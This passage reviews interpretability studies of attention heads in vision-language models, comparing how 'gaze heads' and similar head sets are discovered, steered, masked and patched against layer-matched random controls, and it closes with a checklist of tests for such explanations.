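A head scores 0.5 if it puts half of its attention on whichever panel the question names, but only 0.5 / 6 = 0.08 if it always puts half of its attention on the first panel. Gandikota and Bau called the 100 highest-scoring of the 1,152 heads "gaze heads". Most are in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip, the gaze heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

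To steer the model, the researchers changed these heads' attention scores before the softmax. They added a constant $\delta$ to the scores of the target panel's tokens, subtracted it from those of the other panels, and left the scores of text tokens unchanged. The effect on the text is still large, because all the weights must sum to one. For an invented head that starts with 0.2 of its attention on the target panel, the weights become:

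| $\delta$ | Target panel | Other panels | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Gandikota and Bau used $\delta$ = 10,000, at which the steered heads can no longer read any text that follows the panel. They asked for the main event in 500 new strips and steered the model to each panel in turn. Claude Sonnet, a commercial language model, judged which panel each answer fitted best:

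| Heads steered | Answers that fitted the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image | 69.0% |
| 100 localization heads | 60.2% |
| 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 16.7 per cent. Steering every head probably failed because it left the model unable to read the question.

The 83.1 per cent accuracy is the highest in several comparisons. With four other wordings of the question, accuracy fell to as low as 64.7 per cent. It was 63.2 per cent with 50 gaze heads and 73.0 per cent with 200, instead of the original 100. The random control's score also depends on where its heads come from. It rose from 14.6 to 38.6 per cent when the researchers drew them from the lower half of the gaze ranking, though the gaze heads still did much better.

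Steering worked on COCO photographs as well as comic strips. In the photographs, the model named the object in the target region in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent for random heads. The researchers could also switch the target about every 50 words while the model was writing. The model kept numbering its panels "1, 2, 3" but described the ones the researchers had chosen.

Peak accuracy was between 62.7 and 72.9 per cent in six other models, including InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Gandikota and Bau report no comparable set of heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B or Bunny-3B, and suggest that this is because these models' vision encoders stayed frozen during training. The contrast is less sharp when each model's score is compared with that of random heads. InternVL3.5-8B scored 62.7 per cent against 31.0 for random heads, a difference of 32 points, while LLaVA-1.5-13B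 scored 39.0 against 13.8, a difference of 25 points.

These experiments establish that gaze heads can steer what the model describes. They do not test whether the model needs them.

### Twelve ways to find the heads

Kadir and Sonntag tested both properties on the same heads in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*. They noted that the gaze score involves several choices that could have been made differently, as does the score for visual retrieval heads, which attend from the text to a described object. They varied three of these choices in Qwen3-VL-8B:

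- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the final token, the question tokens or the tokens of the model's answer.
- The strips consisted of comic panels or COCO photographs.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings. In each, they ranked the heads by their average attention to the target region $T$ from the chosen set of text positions $Q$:

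$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}\right]$$

They then compared the top 100 heads from different settings:

| What changes | Heads shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same strips) | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 (78–91) |
| Type of question | 55 (35–79) |
| Tokens whose attention is measured | 49 (36–79) |

The figures in the last three rows are medians, with ranges in brackets. The median of 49 combines two different results. Lists based on the final token shared only 36 to 47 heads with lists based on the question tokens. Lists based on the question tokens shared 70 to 79 heads with lists based on the answer tokens when the question named an object. The main divide is therefore between the final token and the other two. Sampling noise can't explain it, since repeating the same setting gives almost the same list.

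### Steering and masking scores

For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and asked a multiple-choice question in which each option corresponds to one photograph. They steered a set of heads $S$ in the same way as Gandikota and Bau, with the same strength of 10,000. If $c$ is the correct letter, $d$ a wrong one and $P(c)$ the probability of $c$ among the four letters, the score is

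$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\right]$$

The arrow means that the heads attend to that letter's photograph. If the probability of the correct letter is 0.8 when the heads attend to its photograph and 0.3 when they attend to the wrong one, the score is 0.5. A general preference for one letter cancels out because it affects both terms.

The masking test shows one photograph and asks which of four things is in it. The researchers block $S$ from attending to any image token and measure the drop in $P(c)$. They repeat this with an unrelated photograph that shows none of the four options, and subtract the second drop from the first:

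$$\text{NCS}(S) = \left[P(c) - P_{\text{mask}}(c)\right]_{\text{matched}} - \left[P(c) - P_{\text{mask}}(c)\right]_{\text{unrelated}}$$

These heads were found using COCO photographs, named objects and attention from the question tokens. Masking them lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 on the matching photograph and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on the unrelated one. The score is the drop plus the rise, 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

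The researchers compared each discovered set of heads with 20 control sets of layer-matched random heads. If $b$ of $R$ control sets score at least as high as the discovered set, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. With 20 control sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is too high to remain significant after correction for testing 12 settings. They therefore drew 250 control sets for the two most promising settings, which lowered the minimum to 0.004 before correction and 0.048 after it.

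| Strips | Question | Attention from | Steering score | Steering, mean of random sets | Masking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | Position | Final token | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Comics | Position | Answer | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Comics | Position | Question | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Comics | Object | Final token | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Comics | Object | Answer | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
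| Comics | Object | Question | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Photographs | Position | Final token | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Photographs | Position | Answer | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Photographs | Position | Question | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Photographs | Object | Final token | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Photographs | Object | Answer | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Photographs | Object | Question | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

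The average masking score of the random sets was within 0.004 of zero in every setting. Heads found from the question tokens scored 0.083 higher on average than heads found from the final token. In the two settings that combined a named object with the question tokens, the heads scored higher than all 250 of their random sets, and only these two settings remained significant after the correction.

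General damage to the model doesn't account for this. Masking 400 random heads gave a score of 0.025, and masking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image gave −0.002. Random heads matched for both layer and attention to the image did not reproduce the effect. But the 100 heads described as needed are needed only in a modest sense, since the model still gave the correct letter a probability of 0.88 without them. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers hid only the correct photograph in a grid from the heads. Sets of heads found from the question or answer tokens accounted for 25 to 53 per cent of the largest possible effect, while sets found from the final token accounted for at most 1 per cent.

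No discovered set steered the answer significantly better than its random controls. The one with the largest advantage scored 0.17 against a random average of −0.09, but two of its 20 random sets did at least as well. Individual layer-matched random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who used only one as a control could conclude that almost any discovered heads are special, or that almost none are, depending on the draw. Gandikota and Bau compared their gaze heads with a single random set.

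This shows that steering with gaze heads doesn't carry over to every task. The audit's version of the gaze heads, found on comics, had a steering score of zero on the grids of photographs. That doesn't overturn the original result on comic strips, where the answers were free text and the gap was 68 points.

The strength of the intervention may be part of the problem. At a strength of 10,000, every steered head stops attending to text, including randomly chosen heads that normally carry the question or the options. Losing that information could push the answer in almost any direction, which would explain why random sets vary so much. At a strength of 3, heads keep some of their attention to text. In a pilot at that strength, the two sets that combined a named object with the question tokens scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. Kadir and Sonntag used only five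 random sets per setting, so the pilot is suggestive at best, but weaker steering may well be a better test.

### Does multiple choice favour heads at the question?

All the masking results come from multiple-choice questions. Salazar and colleagues found that listing possible answers shifts recognition towards the text-mediated route, so this format probably favours heads identified from the question tokens. Heads that carry image information directly to the final token would contribute little.

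The position of the effect fits this explanation. The best COCO set scored 0.140 when the researchers applied the mask only to text positions between the image and the final token, and 0.000 when they applied it only at the final token. The masking test also resembles the way these heads were found, because its options are object names and "Find the truck" picks out heads that attend from an object's name to the object.

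The question format is probably not the only reason the final-token heads look unnecessary, because an open question could have the same effect. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route from the image to the final token, Qwen3-VL-4B could still name objects, even when the question listed no options. A fairer test would ask "What is the main object?" and mask each set of heads at the final token, both with and without blocking the question tokens from attending to the image.

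One exception is Qwen3.5-9B, where heads found from the final token scored 0.223, about as high as the others. If this model, like Qwen3.5-2B, has ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, any list of 100 heads would include a large share of its heads, so the lists would hardly differ.

### A patching test of the gaze heads

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closer to an explanation in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked "What is the letter inside the star?" They then patched activations between two runs with different images and questions.

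Suppose the question in the source run is about the star in panel 5, and the question in the target run is about the heart in panel 2. The researchers copied only the queries of certain heads at the final token from the source run into the target run. If these queries carry the location "panel 5", the model should now answer with the letter in panel 5 of the target run's image, which is not the normal answer in either run.

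For 32 heads in layers 19 to 34, this happened in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0 per cent for 32 random heads from the same layers. When the researchers instead gave the 32 heads the image values from the source run, the model answered with the letter in panel 2 of the source image in 93.7 per cent of cases. The queries therefore determine where the heads read, while the letter they retrieve comes from the image values.

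Of these 32 heads, 23 were among the original 100 gaze heads. The full 100 were less effective, at 64.2 and 50.0 per cent in the two tests. The comparison favours the 32 because the researchers selected them on this task, while the original 100 were selected using comic strips. When the researchers repeated the search for questions about shapes or drawn objects, they found partly different heads.

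The heads were sufficient but not necessary. When only these 32 heads at the final token and the word for the shape could read the image, the model still gave the right letter 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent when random heads replaced the 32. Blocking the 32 heads from the image, however, left 88.2 per cent of the answers correct, because tokens between the word for the shape and the final token had also read the letter. Accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent only when the researchers blocked both paths. If they had masked only the heads, the heads would have seemed hardly to matter.

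### Changing the words in a caption

*Head Pursuit* uses heads to control which words a model writes. For each head, an algorithm searches the head's output for directions that correspond to words on a list, such as the names of colours. It picks the word that best fits the output across many images, subtracts the fitted part, and repeats this up to 50 times. It then ranks heads by how much of the variation in their output the chosen words account for.

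The edit multiplies the output of the top heads by a constant. A constant of −1 inverts the output to suppress the words, and a constant of 5 amplifies it to encourage them. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, editing 16 heads had these effects on captions, as a percentage of the unedited model's values:

| Words | Edit | Frequency of the words | Caption quality | Frequency with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
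| Colours | Inverted | 18% | 91% | 115% |
| Colours | Amplified | 139% | 92% | 102% |
| Sentiments | Inverted | 10% | 98% | 132% |
| Sentiments | Amplified | 497% | 90% | 88% |
| Quantities | Inverted | 10% | 83% | 103% |
| Quantities | Amplified | 150% | 93% | 96% |

The quality measure, CIDEr, compares a caption with captions written by people. One edit removed the word "pink" from the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater".

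The controls are well suited to testing a claim about steering. The random figures are medians over ten sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as the discovered set but none of the same heads. The controls also show that the method stops being specific when too many heads are inverted. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inverting eight discovered heads reduced colour words to 14 per cent, while inverting random heads left them at 99 per cent. With 32 heads, the figures were 44 per cent for the discovered set and 51 per cent for the random sets. The random edits also reduced caption quality to 38 per cent, so most of the colour words missing from that control probably disappeared because the captions were broken.

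The experiment is less informative about whether the model needs a head to write a word. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "pink", inverting the head makes it subtract 2, so the logit falls by 4. Ablating the head would lower the logit by only 2. Inversion can therefore suppress a word that the model would still have written without the head.

The heads may also matter more for writing colour words than for seeing colours, since the method selects them by how well their output matches words. Amplifying the quantity heads changed "Two women walking dogs on leashes" to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". This scores as a success because the caption has more number words, whether or not the numbers are right.

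### Reducing invented objects

Correcting object hallucination, in which a model mentions something that isn't in the photograph, is harder than suppressing a category of words. The edit should remove "frisbee" from a caption only when there is no frisbee in the photograph.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues more than halved the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an invented object by raising attention to the image in layers 5 to 18. Their comparison with later layers is a useful control for the choice of layers. But it doesn't show that particular heads are responsible, because they didn't compare this with raising attention in random heads from the same layers.

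Gandikota and Bau describe a more selective method, MaskCD, which masks only heads with unusually high attention to the image. The model runs once normally and once with these heads masked, and the method subtracts the masked run's logits from the normal ones. Suppose masking lowers the logit for "frisbee" from 6.0 to 5.5 and the logit for "dog" from 5.5 to 2.0. Subtracting half of the masked logits reduces "frisbee" more, because it depended less on the image. This leaves 3.25 for "frisbee" and 4.5 for "dog", so the model now writes "dog".

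MaskCD works only if masking the heads removes information about the image. In the audit, masking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. The audit used a different model, and MaskCD selects heads relative to others in the same layer, so the result doesn't refute MaskCD, but it is a reason to check whether masking layer-matched random heads reduces hallucination just as well. According to Kadir and Sonntag, Sandhu and colleagues used layer-matched random heads in a 2026 study of object hallucination in LLaVA.

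*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) applies causal tracing to the same problem. The equivalent control for an edit to traced representations is the same edit at random positions in the same layers.

Any of these methods also needs a check on how many real objects remain in the captions. If a caption mentions eight real objects and two invented ones, and an edit leaves four real and one invented, the edit has halved the number of invented objects. But one in five of the objects mentioned is still invented, and half of the real ones are gone.

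### Tests for an explanation

Before presenting a set of heads as an explanation of an answer, a researcher should be able to meet these conditions:

1. The heads remain largely the same when the search is repeated on other examples, and the claim states which question and which tokens' attention were used to find them.
2. The number of heads is chosen on different examples from those used for the final result. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues used 200 pairs to rank heads, 100 to choose how many to keep, and 500 for their results.
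3. The effect exceeds that of many layer-matched random sets, at least 20 for a single test and more if the study tests several sets.
4. Blocking the heads from the image harms answers that depend on it but not answers that the text alone provides. In the audit, masking the best COCO set left a question of the second kind unchanged.
5. If blocking the heads has no effect, the researcher also blocks other routes that might hold a copy. The result should hold for open questions as well as multiple choice.
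6. Patching the heads produces a specific answer that the researcher predicted in advance, such as the letter in panel 5, and not just a lower score.
7. The proposed path disappears when the heads can't respond to it. In the experiment with shapes and letters, patching earlier heads at the word for the shape also moved the answer to the source's panel. When Gandikota and colleagues held the queries of the 32 gaze heads at their original values, the original answer returned in 98.4 per cent of cases. When they held random heads instead, the patch still changed the answer in 86.5 per cent.
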